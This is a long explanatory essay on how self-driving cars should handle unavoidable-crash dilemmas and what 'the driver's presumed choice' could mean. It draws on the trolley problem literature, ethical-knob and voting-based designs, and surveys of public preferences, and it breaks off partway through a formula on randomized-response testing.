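# Self-driving car crash dilemmas and the driver's presumed choice

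## What an unavoidable-crash dilemma is

A self-driving car may be unable to prevent a collision but still able to steer, so its software affects who gets hurt. According to Nyholm's *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (2018), philosophers began publishing on such crashes in 2014, a few years after legal scholars did. Some want the car to protect its occupants, and some want it to minimize total harm. Others hold that it should do what its driver would have chosen. Judging that last proposal requires knowing what kind of crash it is meant for.

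Jason Millar, who then taught robot ethics at Carleton University, described a well-known example, the tunnel problem, in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). You are riding in an autonomous car on a single-lane mountain road, quickly approaching a narrow tunnel. A child tries to run across the road and trips in the middle of the lane, just in front of the entrance. The car can only drive on and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you.

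### Four conditions

An unavoidable-crash dilemma is a situation in which every manoeuvre open to the car risks serious harm to someone, and the manoeuvres differ in whom they endanger. Four conditions have to hold together:

1. The car cannot prevent harm. Whatever mix of braking and steering it uses, somebody runs a serious risk.
2. At least two manoeuvres remain. A car sliding helplessly on ice has one path left, and its software has nothing to choose.
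3. The manoeuvres endanger different people. Suppose a car with one person aboard must hit either a parked lorry or a concrete pillar, with nobody else about. The only thing to settle is which would hurt that person less.
4. The system can tell the manoeuvres apart in time. Its sensors and software must register who is in each path while the car can still turn.

Most of this is generally agreed. Nyholm calls the programming of crashes an ethical choice because some crashes leave several options, each of which puts different people at risk. Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, likewise starts from a car that cannot avoid crashing and risks causing harm however it crashes.

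The condition about time addresses an objection by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, reported in Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019). Himmelreich argues that a car travelling slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to face such a dilemma, and that a car travelling fast enough to face one will probably lack the control to carry out a decision. Whether real crashes ever happen between those two speeds is disputed. The definition needs the condition either way, because a driver's preference can't affect what the car does if the car has no time to act on it.

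Two options can endanger "different people" even if some people are in danger either way. In an example that Keeling takes from the earlier literature, a bus on a two-lane bridge swerves into the car's lane, and the car can either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Both options endanger the car's occupants, but only braking endangers the bus passengers.

### Three crashes

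Whether the tunnel problem meets the conditions depends on a distance that Millar leaves out. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, observes that the collisions in published cases are "inevitable" in the sense that the obstacle lies within the car's stopping distance. That distance is roughly

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes bite and $a$ the deceleration. Take a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, which are round figures for a dry road. A car at 50 km/h then stops in about 15 metres, and a car at 100 km/h in about 54.

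If the child is 30 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 100 km/h, it cannot stop in time. The wall is the only alternative, so the case is a dilemma between occupant and pedestrian. At 50 km/h the car can stop with half the distance to spare. There is then no dilemma, even if the occupant is frightened, and no reason to ask what the occupant would have preferred. Davnall advises against assuming that the brakes have failed in these cases, because brake failures on modern vehicles are rare and seldom come without warning, and a self-driving car would monitor its brakes closely.

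A choice between one pedestrian and several has the same structure. Davnall quotes an example from a lecture by Fiona Woollard in which a tree falls in front of a driverless car with five passengers. One pedestrian is walking on the right-hand pavement, and a crowd of schoolchildren is waiting for a bus on the left. The car can hit the tree or mount either pavement, and each option endangers different people. Most people would rule out the left-hand pavement at once, but the case still meets the conditions because they concern how the options are laid out, not how hard the choice is.

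The philosopher Patrick Lin imagined a car that must swerve towards either an eight-year-old girl or an eighty-year-old grandmother, and will hit both if it does not swerve. Davnall doubts that a car could make distinctions of that kind. If its sensors register only a "pedestrian" on each side, the car cannot apply a rule about sparing the young or follow a driver's wish to spare them. Whether the car meets the condition of telling its manoeuvres apart therefore depends on the rule, because the system has to detect the differences that the rule mentions.

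### The trolley problem

Much of the writing on these crashes borrows from the trolley problem, which began in a paper about abortion. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the chosen track will die. Foot thought it was clear that the driver should steer toward the one man. She compared him with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people are appalled by the idea of framing him, even though it also trades one life for five.

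She explains this by distinguishing negative duties to refrain from injuring people from positive duties to bring them aid. The tram driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so two negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure someone to bring aid, and the duty to aid is generally the weaker one.

Thomson, in *The Trolley Problem*, retold the story with a trolley whose brakes fail. In the two best-known trolley cases, someone other than the driver must choose. In one, a bystander can pull a switch to send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, uses "the trolley problem" to name the question behind all these stories: why are some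 people, using some methods, permitted to kill a few to save many, when others using other methods are not?

Foot's distinction applies to some car cases. Keeling describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A nearby self-driving car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will hit the crowd, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but deflecting him from the crowd. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, although more people will die, because requiring it to kill would be too demanding. If that is right, the number of deaths is not the only thing that matters. Foot's reasoning is less helpful in the tunnel problem, where one life is at stake on each side and "do the least injury" therefore doesn't favour either choice.

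The analogy is also loose because the bystander in the classic case can do nothing and let the trolley run, while a car in an emergency has no equivalent option. Davnall points out that the car will be braking as hard as it can on either path. Nobody can therefore defend one path by saying that the car merely let events take their course.

In 2016 Sven Nyholm and his collaborator Jilles Smids set out three further differences, and these have shaped the debate since.

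One difference from the trolley problem is when the decision is made and who makes it. A person at the switch, or at the wheel, has to judge on the spot, and the law shows some leniency for that. As Davnall relates the argument, what a self-driving car should do is decided in a laboratory or a design meeting before the first car leaves the factory. The designers have time to think, so they can't use haste as an excuse, and their decision will govern every car built to the design. Keeling describes a view on which the values in the software ought to be a compromise among all the relevant stakeholders, which makes the matter political as much as moral. Nyholm says the trolley literature considers a very small set of morally relevant factors and ignores the rest, which people who program real cars cannot do.

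Trolley cases and real crashes also differ in how people treat responsibility. When a student asks whether the person who pushes the heavy man off the footbridge would go to jail, Nyholm notes, philosophy teachers usually reply that the class should set that aside. After a real crash, responsibility is among the first things people ask about. Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its test cars hit a bus in 2016. Uber sought a settlement with the family of Elaine Herzberg, whom one of its test cars killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Responsibility may also bear on who should run the risk. Nyholm cites two philosophers, Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, who argue that people on the tracks are stipulated to be equally innocent, while people on the road often are not. In another of Woollard's examples, three drunken pedestrians stumble in front of a car carrying a mother and child,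 and the car can avoid them only by hitting a wall. Hitting the wall would endanger fewer people, but many people would want to know who created the danger before they agreed to it.

The remaining difference is that real crashes involve risks rather than certain outcomes. Foot herself remarked that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold and survive, but she set the point aside. That is hard to do with cars. If the child in the tunnel problem is 10 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, then on the same assumptions about the brakes, the car hits the child at about 32 km/h. The child may well survive, and so may the occupant if the car hits the wall instead.

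How much does this matter? Keeling argues that it leaves the usefulness of trolley cases intact. On the standard theory of decisions under risk, the car should take the action that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Here each $\omega_i$ is a way the world might be (the pedestrian steps out or stays put, for example), $cr(\omega_i)$ is the degree of belief that the world is that way, and $u(x_i)$ is the moral value of what the action would then bring about. Trolley cases help to determine $u$, which is needed before anyone can compute an expected value. Uncertainty enters through $cr$. Davnall argues that value and uncertainty can't be separated this neatly, because which risks one may impose on one person to save another is itself a moral question, and a controlled harm differs morally from a manoeuvre that could have almost any outcome.

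Keeling's argument seems to give enough reason not to dismiss the cases, but it does not show that an answer to a trolley case settles the version with risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that braking leaves the child with a 30 per cent chance of dying, while hitting the wall gives the occupant a 10 per cent chance. Somebody who values the two lives equally has no preference in Millar's original tunnel problem but would clearly prefer the wall here. Somebody who would save herself in the original now has to say whether her own life counts for more than three times the child's, which her answer to the tunnel problem did not settle.

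### Who is driving

Who counts as "the driver" is clearer in a tram than in a car that steers itself. The usual reference is the scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineers' standards body SAE International. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reproduces SAE's chart, which shows whether the person in the driver's seat is driving at each level.

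| Level | SAE's name | What the feature does while engaged | Who is driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Gives warnings and momentary help | The human |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers, or controls speed | The human, who must supervise |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | The human, who must supervise |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Drives under limited conditions | The system, until it asks the human to drive |
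| 4 | High Driving Automation | Drives under limited conditions and never requires the human to take over | The system |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | The system |

At levels 3 to 5, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task are called an automated driving system (ADS). The level describes the feature in use. One car may offer both a level 2 and a level 3 feature, so the person behind the wheel can stop being the driver and become the driver again within a single trip. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it intervenes only briefly and does not change the human's role.

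Up to level 2, the human makes the choice in a crash by steering or failing to steer, so nobody has to presume what the driver would choose. This includes some crashes that people describe as self-driving car crashes. In May 2016, a man died when his Tesla Model S, in "autopilot mode", hit a truck, and Nyholm counts him as the first person killed in a self-driving car. But Autopilot is a level 2 system, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, so on SAE's scale the man was driving.

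At level 3, the person in the seat is a fallback user, who must drive when the system signals. A level 4 vehicle may be a local driverless taxi, perhaps without pedals or a steering wheel, whose passenger neither bought the car nor set it up. The taxi may also be empty, in which case Millar's tunnel would pose no dilemma, because hitting the wall would wreck the taxi without killing anyone.

### What the car should do, and who should decide

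Millar wrote his Robohub piece to separate the question of how the car should react from the question of who should decide how it reacts. He thought public debate had neglected the second question. His own answer, by analogy with consent in medicine, is that drivers often should decide. Neither question is about what the person in the car ought to do. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* explicitly treats the issue as how to program the car, and rejects a user override as a solution because there may be no time to use it.

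What the car should do and who should decide are separate questions. Two people may agree that the car should brake in a straight line but disagree over whether a legislature, a manufacturer or the owner should set that rule. Two others may agree that owners should decide but choose opposite settings for the same road. The two questions also need different kinds of evidence. Facts about tyres and braking help to show which manoeuvre is least dangerous, but they cannot show that a manufacturer has the authority to impose it on someone whose life is at stake. A good argument for the owner's authority also does not make the owner's choice a good one for the child in the road.

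## What "the driver's presumed choice" can mean

Suppose a legislature ruled that a self-driving car must do what its driver would have chosen. Engineers would still not know what to build. Nobody can ask the driver in the last second before a crash, so somebody has to attribute a choice to her. There are at least five ways of doing it:

1. Her stated choice is the preference that she recorded in advance, for instance with a control in the car.
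2. Her inferred choice is the preference that best explains her past conduct, on the road and off it.
3. Her likely reaction is what she would in fact have done with her hands and feet in that second, reflexes included.
4. Her considered choice is what she would choose if she were calm, had time and knew the relevant facts, but kept her own values.
5. The majority choice is what most people would choose in the same crash.

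A stated choice leaves a record that anyone can look up. A likely reaction or considered choice has to be predicted, and nobody can check the prediction afterwards because the car handles the crash instead of the driver.

### A dial in the car

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017), from the University of Bologna, describes the best-known design for recording a choice, an imagined control with three settings. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its own passengers to save other people, and in egoistic mode it does the reverse. In impartial mode, it counts every life equally and picks the option with the fewest deaths. The tunnel problem has one life on each side, and the paper leaves open whether an impartial car should then favour the passenger, favour the other person or choose at random, so a driver who chooses impartial mode has not decided what happens in the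 tunnel.

The knob also has no effect when the passenger is safe. If the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, it minimises deaths at every setting. The user can set only how much the people inside the car count against the people outside it. The Conversation's *Self-driving cars need ‘adjustable ethics’ set by owners*, from 2014, takes a different menu of four options from Patrick Lin: value everyone equally, put certain categories of people first, protect yourself above all, or keep property damage and legal liability as low as possible. A driver who would die for a child but not for another adult could express that preference on Lin's menu but not with the knob.

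Since real crashes involve risks, Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns continuously. Its position $x$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the passenger's life, and $1-x$ is the weight of the other person's. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability $p$ and driving on would kill the other person with probability $q$, the car swerves when

$$x\,p < (1-x)\,q$$

At $x = 0.6$, the passenger gives her own life one and a half times the weight of a stranger's. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$, the two sides are 0.30 and 0.36, so the car swerves. If $q$ falls to 0.7, the right-hand side falls to 0.28 and the car drives on, although an impartial car would still swerve. In the version of the tunnel problem with a 10 per cent risk to the occupant and a 30 per cent risk to the child, the car hits the wall whenever $x$ is below 0.75.

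At $x = 0.95$ the car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose its passenger to a 10 per cent risk of death. The designers doubt that this would be lawful and leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness the knob may allow, so even a stated choice would be limited by law.

In practice, people may never touch the knob. Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, cite studies of retirement contributions, organ donation and consumer technology in which most people kept the default, even when the choice was a simple yes or no. If the owner leaves the knob at the factory setting, her "stated choice" is really the manufacturer's. Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, accepts that defaults matter this much and argues that the default should be mandatory, with limited control for the user. That may be a sensible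 policy, but whoever sets the default will then make most of the choices.

### Reading the driver's record

Etzioni and Etzioni, a sociologist and a computer scientist, would rather infer people's moral preferences from their behavior than ask about them. Their "ethics bot" is a program that estimates a person's preferences from many thousands of records of what she has done, taken from the internet and her own devices, and then instructs her machines to follow those preferences. If she buys recycled paper, drives a Prius and gives money to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, the bot sets her car to buy cleaner fuel and to switch off the engine when it stops. They count Nest's thermostat, which records a household's habits for a week and then sets the temperature to suit them, as a very simple ethics bot. They call anything more ambitious a research agenda.

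They propose using such a bot only for matters the law leaves open, such as how much room to give pedestrians beyond the legal minimum, and not for crashes. In the rare crash that neither the law nor the bot covers, they would let the car choose at random whom to harm and have no-fault insurance compensate the victims.

One reason for their restraint is that the record contains almost nothing relevant. Etzioni and Etzioni cite American figures for 2013 of 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 12,000 miles a year, a car would have to record its owner's driving for over a century to capture one injury and for more than 7,000 years to capture one death, and few of those crashes would involve a choice of victim. The bot would have to extrapolate from generosity and caution in ordinary life. Giving money to a children's hospital is weak evidence that someone would die to save a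 child, and someone who buys a Prius may want to save on petrol rather than protect the environment.

### A second to react, or an evening to think

Copying the driver's likely reaction has a certain appeal because the crash would end as it would have in an ordinary car. But it would also prevent the software from choosing in situations where the driver could not. In the tunnel example, the child is 30 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 100 km/h, so it covers that distance in about 1.1 seconds. A surprised driver can easily need that long just to reach the brake, so she would have had no chance to choose between the child and the wall, although the software could.

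It is also unclear whether the car should imitate the driver as she is when rested or when tired. Suppose she bought a self-driving car because she comes home exhausted from night shifts. She may react differently at the end of a shift than on a good morning, and on some nights she would have hit the child without seeing it.

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* describes a similar gap between a person's act and their judgement. A doctor, still groggy from sleep, learns that a kidney has become available and that he has a few minutes to decide which patient will get it. He has no time to read the charts, and he presumably likes some patients more than others. A hospital ethics committee with time to review the facts and exchange views is in a much better position to decide. Anyone who wanted to know what the doctor really thought would ask him the next day, with the charts in front of him. The driver's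 considered choice is likewise the one the driver would make with time and the relevant facts.

It is hard to decide how much to correct, because nobody has a test that separates a driver's errors from her values in every case. A driver may believe that hitting the wall means certain death when her car's airbags and crumple zone give her a fair chance of surviving, and correcting that mistake doesn't change her values. She may also care more about her own life than about a stranger's. If the correction also removes that preference as a bias, every driver's considered choice starts to look the same, and there is little point in calling it hers. If the correction leaves the preference in, her considered choice may be as selfish as the egoistic setting on the knob.

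### Putting it to a vote

The majority choice needs no information about the driver. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a working version from the answers of 1,303,778 people on Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors 13 crash dilemmas per session and asked which outcome they preferred. Each outcome is a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$ that records how many people of each type would die, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. The system works in four steps:

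1. It collects the answers, about 18 million comparisons in all.
2. For each voter $i$ it learns a list of weights $\boldsymbol{\beta}_i$. The model says that the voter prefers outcome $\mathbf{x}$ to outcome $\mathbf{z}$ with probability $\Phi(\boldsymbol{\beta}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{z}))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a large difference in score makes the preference nearly certain.
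3. It averages all the weights into one list, $\bar{\boldsymbol{\beta}}$. This happens in advance, because a car has no time to consult a million models in an emergency.
4. In a crash, the car picks the available outcome with the highest score $\bar{\boldsymbol{\beta}} \cdot \mathbf{x}$.

The last step applies only if the car has no technical solution and the law doesn't settle the choice. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, under their model, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support will accept the outcome with the highest score.

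With two options, the averaged model agreed with a simulated vote among the individual models in 98.2 per cent of 3,000 test cases, so averaging rarely changes the result. This does not establish that the individual models match the people, who answered only about 14 questions each. In a separate trial with artificial voters, 30 answers per voter produced the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time. The outcomes also leave out probabilities and degrees of injury, as the researchers acknowledge, so the system cannot compare a 10 per cent risk with a 30 per cent risk.

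Averaging voters' weights can give a different result from counting their votes. Suppose two voters slightly favour sparing the child, with a weight of 0.2 each, and a third strongly favours sparing the occupant, with a weight of 1. The average favours the occupant by 0.2, although two of the three voters would spare the child.

In a large population the distortion tends to disadvantage minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a simplified population of two groups, each with uniform views. By their formula, a minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of disputes if the groups disagree about half of all cases, but only about 13 per cent if they disagree about five cases in six. If the groups exaggerate their views to pull the average towards them, either their reported views never stabilise or the majority wins every dispute.

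A driver in that minority would own a car that regularly acts against her views. The car's choice can still be her presumed choice if the vote serves as evidence of what she would choose. When nothing is known about a person, the best guess may be that she thinks as most people do, and that guess should change as soon as better information is available. Noothigattu and colleagues instead use the vote to find the outcome that society regards as least catastrophic, regardless of what the particular driver thinks.

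The data weren't gathered for that purpose. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Edmond Awad, who helped run the website, said its original aim was purely descriptive. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises the related objection that even if the voting system produces "credible" decisions, as its designers claim, those decisions aren't necessarily ethical. This objection matters less if the vote is only used to guess what the driver would want, since an accurate guess may be that she would choose wrongly.

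### One driver in the tunnel

Helen, an invented driver, is alone in her car, travelling at 100 km/h with the child 30 metres ahead. As in Millar's original story, she will kill the child if she drives on and die if she hits the wall.

| Reading | What is true of Helen | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Stated choice | She set the knob to egoistic years ago, when her small son rode with her every day | Drives on |
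| Inferred choice | She crawls past schools, gives blood and supports a children's hospital | Hits the wall |
| Likely reaction | She would have frozen with the wheel straight | Drives on |
| Considered choice | She believes that whoever brings a car onto the road should bear its dangers | Hits the wall |
| Majority choice | Most people would save themselves | Drives on |

The last row is based on a poll that Bracanović cites in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, in which 64 per cent of participants, imagining themselves in the car, said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. Moral Machine visitors judge other people's crashes as onlookers, and a majority of them might well send Helen into the wall. "What most people would choose" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether those people imagine themselves in the car or watching from outside.

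The example is contrived to produce different answers, and another driver might get the same answer five times. But Helen isn't unusual. She turned the knob one way for her son and forgot to turn it back, she is kinder than that setting suggests, and she would freeze in an emergency. Contissa and colleagues expect users to adjust the knob as circumstances change, and mention having a child on board as one occasion for doing so.

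### Patients who cannot speak

Doctors often have to decide for a patient who can't say what she wants. Medical ethics ranks three ways of deciding, and this ranking is especially influential in American hospitals. If the patient made her wishes known, for example in an advance directive, the doctors follow them. If she didn't, a relative or other surrogate tries to decide as she would have, given her values and the way she lived, which is called substituted judgement. If nobody knows enough about her to do that, the doctors do what is in her best interests.

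Part of this ranking applies to cars. A knob setting resembles an advance directive, and either may have been made for other circumstances. Substituted judgement combines the inferred choice with the considered choice, because a surrogate uses evidence from the patient's life to work out what she would decide on reflection rather than in a panic. Nothing in the ranking corresponds to the likely reaction. If Helen's car used the same order, it would follow the knob setting first and drive on, unless somebody could show that the setting no longer reflected her wishes.

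The final step transfers badly to cars because a driver's best interests nearly always lie in surviving. A car that fell back on those interests when it had no information about its driver would protect her, so leaving the knob unset would in effect set it to egoistic.

The larger failure of the medical analogy is that someone other than the driver may bear the consequences. A patient who refuses a ventilator decides about her own life, and her authority to do so is the reason for honouring her wishes once she can no longer speak. No hospital would honour a directive in which she claimed a ventilator that was keeping another patient alive. Bracanović argues that he can presume a delivery driver consents to bring him a pizza, but not that the same man consents to be run over so that Bracanović's car avoids the back of a truck. Bracanović also thinks that killing the man would use him merely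 as a means. That seems doubtful in the tunnel problem, where the child's presence does nothing to help the occupant, but his point about consent still applies because the child never agreed to Helen's setting.

So the comparison supports some choices more than others. If Helen is alone and would choose the wall, she is giving up her own life, much as a patient may refuse treatment. If she would choose to drive on, the medical ranking doesn't support her choice, because it isn't meant for decisions about other people. The closer medical parallel is a doctor with one kidney to give and several patients who need it, and nobody would settle that case by asking what one of the patients would have wanted.

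### Owners, passengers and empty seats

So far Helen has been the owner, the only occupant and the person who would otherwise have been driving. That is a reasonable picture of SAE level 3, where a licensed person sits behind the wheel. In other cases, these roles may not all belong to the same person.

If the owner lends the car to a neighbour, the owner and the occupant are different people. The Conversation lets the owner choose the setting, while Contissa and colleagues let the passenger choose it. Leaving the choice to the passenger seems better here, because an owner who lends out the car with the knob on altruistic has chosen to risk the neighbour's life. Etzioni and Etzioni use "owner" to include users, but that doesn't solve the problem for an ethics bot that has analysed the owner's purchases and has no information about the neighbour.

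With several passengers, the number of people at risk affects what the car does, even if everyone agrees. Contissa and colleagues multiply each side by that number. Suppose the setting is again 0.6, swerving carries a 0.5 risk for each passenger, and driving on carries a 0.9 risk for each person outside. With one person on each side, the car swerves. With four passengers and two people outside, the totals become 1.2 for swerving and 0.72 for driving on, so the car drives on even though the setting is the same.

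If the passengers disagree, somebody has to combine their settings, and averaging brings back the difficulties that Feffer and colleagues found. Whatever the voting rule, three passengers who would accept hitting the wall can offer only their own lives, not the fourth passenger's.

A child riding alone has no driving record, and it makes little sense to ask what a six-year-old would have done when driving. A parent could choose the setting, as parents choose a child's medical treatment. Contissa and colleagues allow for an egoistic mode that also protects the user's family, and most parents would presumably want it. In the tunnel, the car would then sacrifice the other child to protect its passenger, because only the passenger's parent could set the knob.

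A robotaxi passenger may not hold a driving licence, so her likely reaction at the wheel means as little as the child's. The operator could ask for her preference when she books, which would at least be a stated choice, though she might make it in a hurry. If the operator doesn't ask and applies one policy to its whole fleet, the company makes the choice, and it has nobody of its own in the car.

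## What people say they would choose and what they do

Presuming that Helen would hit the wall requires evidence about Helen, or at least about people like her. Psychologists have asked thousands of strangers how a self-driving car should crash, and have recorded which way hundreds more steered in simulators. Much of this research was meant to find out what the public would accept from such cars. To support a presumption about one driver's choice, the results would also have to hold for that driver and for real driving.

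### Approving of a car and buying it

The best-known surveys appear in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published in 2016. Science in the Classroom reprints the paper with notes as *Driving on autopilot*. The researchers ran six surveys in 2015 with 1,928 US residents, who earned 25 cents each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

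In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The next survey, with 451 participants, varied the number of pedestrians from one to a hundred. Only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians until it reached the level found in the first survey.

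The answers changed when the researchers asked about buying. In one survey, 259 people imagined riding with somebody else, in some cases a relative. Even with a relative aboard, they rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale for morality. But when they rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, from 1 to 100, the median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and their relative, and 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

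Another 267 people divided 100 points among different crash algorithms, separately for each question. An algorithm that kills the car's own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for cars other people would have, and 33 for a car to buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people tend to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each of them has a reason to ride in one that doesn't. In the last two surveys, participants on average opposed legal enforcement, and their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 if the government regulated the algorithm and 59 if it did not.

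Suppose Helen had taken part and answered like the typical participant. She would think a car facing ten pedestrians ought to hit the wall, but she would prefer to own one that drives on. The two answers are consistent, since people often admire sacrifices they would not sign up for, but it would be hard to say which was her choice. Setting an ethical knob is more like buying a car than judging one, so her stated choice would probably follow her answer about buying, while her considered choice might follow her moral answer.

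The purchase figures also deserve some caution because nobody in these surveys bought anything. A median of 50 for the protective car suggests that many participants were lukewarm about self-driving cars of any kind. Bonnefon and colleagues say the gap reflects opinion at the very start of a public debate and may not last.

### Thirteen dilemmas per visitor

The Moral Machine website collected far more answers. *Autonome Fahrzeuge und moralische Dilemmas* (Mayer, 2022), a doctoral thesis from Düsseldorf, summarises the results that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, based on almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries. Across countries, the three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and younger people over older ones. The website also tested six other factors: sex, fitness, social status, whether the victims were passengers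 or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve.

Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters, whose average preferences differed. People in the cluster of largely North American and European countries leaned more towards letting the car stay on course. Those in the cluster with many East Asian and Islamic countries had a weaker preference for sparing the young and a stronger one for sparing people who obeyed the law. Those in the Latin American and French-speaking cluster were more inclined to spare women, the young and the fit. Anyone using the majority's answer to guess Helen's choice would therefore have to decide which cluster's majority she belonged to.

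A single session provided little evidence of a visitor's preferences. One of the 13 scenarios was random, and the other twelve included two each on sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number. A visitor who tossed a coin for both age scenarios would have a one in four chance of sparing the younger people both times. Such chance results average out over millions of visitors, but two answers are weak evidence of what one visitor wants her car to do. No pair of scenarios was dedicated to the conflict in the tunnel, between a passenger and a pedestrian.

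Visitors also had to sacrifice one side or the other. When Bigman and Gray (2020) added an option to treat people equally, the answers changed. Someone who must choose between saving a girl and saving an old man may save the girl and still not want a car to consider age. The website would record a preference for the young, and a car that used that answer to presume their choice would consider age against their wishes.

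Other critics object to proposed uses of the results. According to *Applying AVWEWM to ethical decision-making during autonomous vehicle crashes*, Hubert Etienne accepts that the results can help us understand how people decide, but denies that this justifies imposing those preferences on cars.

### One life against one

The surveys disagree most about the tunnel problem itself, where one life is at stake on each side. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) showed 807 US residents pictures of a car that must kill either one pedestrian or its one passenger. They told some participants to imagine being the passenger, some the pedestrian and the rest an onlooker. Participants then chose the outcome they thought it was correct to program.

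In the study by Frank and colleagues, 32.4 per cent of those who imagined being the passenger chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 22.8 per cent of those who imagined being the pedestrian and 30.7 per cent of those who imagined being onlookers. So about two thirds of the people who put themselves in the car chose to sacrifice the passenger, which in Helen's case would mean sending her into the wall. In Bonnefon's survey, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger, and in the poll behind the last row of Helen's table, 64 per cent would have saved themselves.

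The three surveys asked different questions. Bonnefon and colleagues asked about the morality of a sacrifice, Frank and colleagues asked which program was correct, and the poll asked people what they themselves would do. The pictures also differed. Frank's pedestrian was using a crossing, which may have made people more sympathetic to him. The answers do not seem to reflect a simple preference for the car to act. In Frank's first study the car had to swerve to kill the passenger, but when Frank and colleagues reversed the picture so that the car was heading for the barrier, they found no clear change in the answers.

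Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, studied how perspective affects these choices in four experiments with 1,390 people in Germany. Participants saw an overhead sketch of a car that would either hit an obstacle, killing everyone inside, or hit the people on the road. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to judge as a passenger, pedestrian or observer. They varied the number of pedestrians from one to ten in two experiments and the number of passengers in the other two.

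People who judged as passengers were always the least willing to sacrifice whoever was in the car, and people who judged as pedestrians were always the most willing. The disagreement narrowed when more lives were at stake, but it remained. Most of those judging as passengers would give up the passenger's life for two or more pedestrians, and most of those judging as pedestrians would give up the pedestrian's life for several passengers. With one life on each side, most people generally favoured saving the pedestrian. The exception was the people judging as passengers in an online panel with an average age of 48.

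An earlier virtual-reality experiment, *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, placed 184 people in the same three roles. According to Mayer and colleagues, passengers and pedestrians disagreed only in a scenario where the passenger seemed likely to be seriously harmed. In that scenario, passengers were less willing than pedestrians to have the car go off a cliff.

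This suggests that a presumption about a driver should rest on answers from people who imagine themselves in the car. But those answers vary widely between surveys. Frank's passengers and the people in the poll all imagined themselves in the car, yet their answers differed by more than 30 percentage points. Changing the perspective within Frank's study moved the answers by about ten points. What "most people" would choose in the tunnel therefore depends on which survey is used.

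### Five seconds or thirty

Frank and colleagues also varied the time for thinking, giving half the participants five seconds to answer and the other half thirty. The hurried participants sacrificed the pedestrian to save the passenger in 21.5 per cent of cases, while those with more time did so in 36.5 per cent.

Part of this gap may come from how the researchers prepared the data. They dropped 198 of the 807 participants, including everyone in the thirty-second group who answered in under seven seconds. People who answer quickly when they have plenty of time may hold firmer views. If those views favour the pedestrian, removing these people only from the thirty-second group would widen the gap. Five seconds to look at a picture and click is also much longer than the 1.1 seconds Helen has.

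Another worry is that people claim to be nobler than they are. Mayer and colleagues tested for this with 1,380 further participants, who all imagined being a lone pedestrian in the path of a car with five passengers. Asked directly, 41.0 per cent said that the car should sacrifice the five to save them. The researchers put the question to the others in a way that concealed their answers. Each person read that same statement together with an innocuous one, such as "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether both or neither were true of them, or exactly one. If $\pi$ is the share of people who want the car to save them and $p$ is the share born in those months, the share who report "both or neither" should be

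$$\lambda = \pi p + (1-\pi)(1-p)$$

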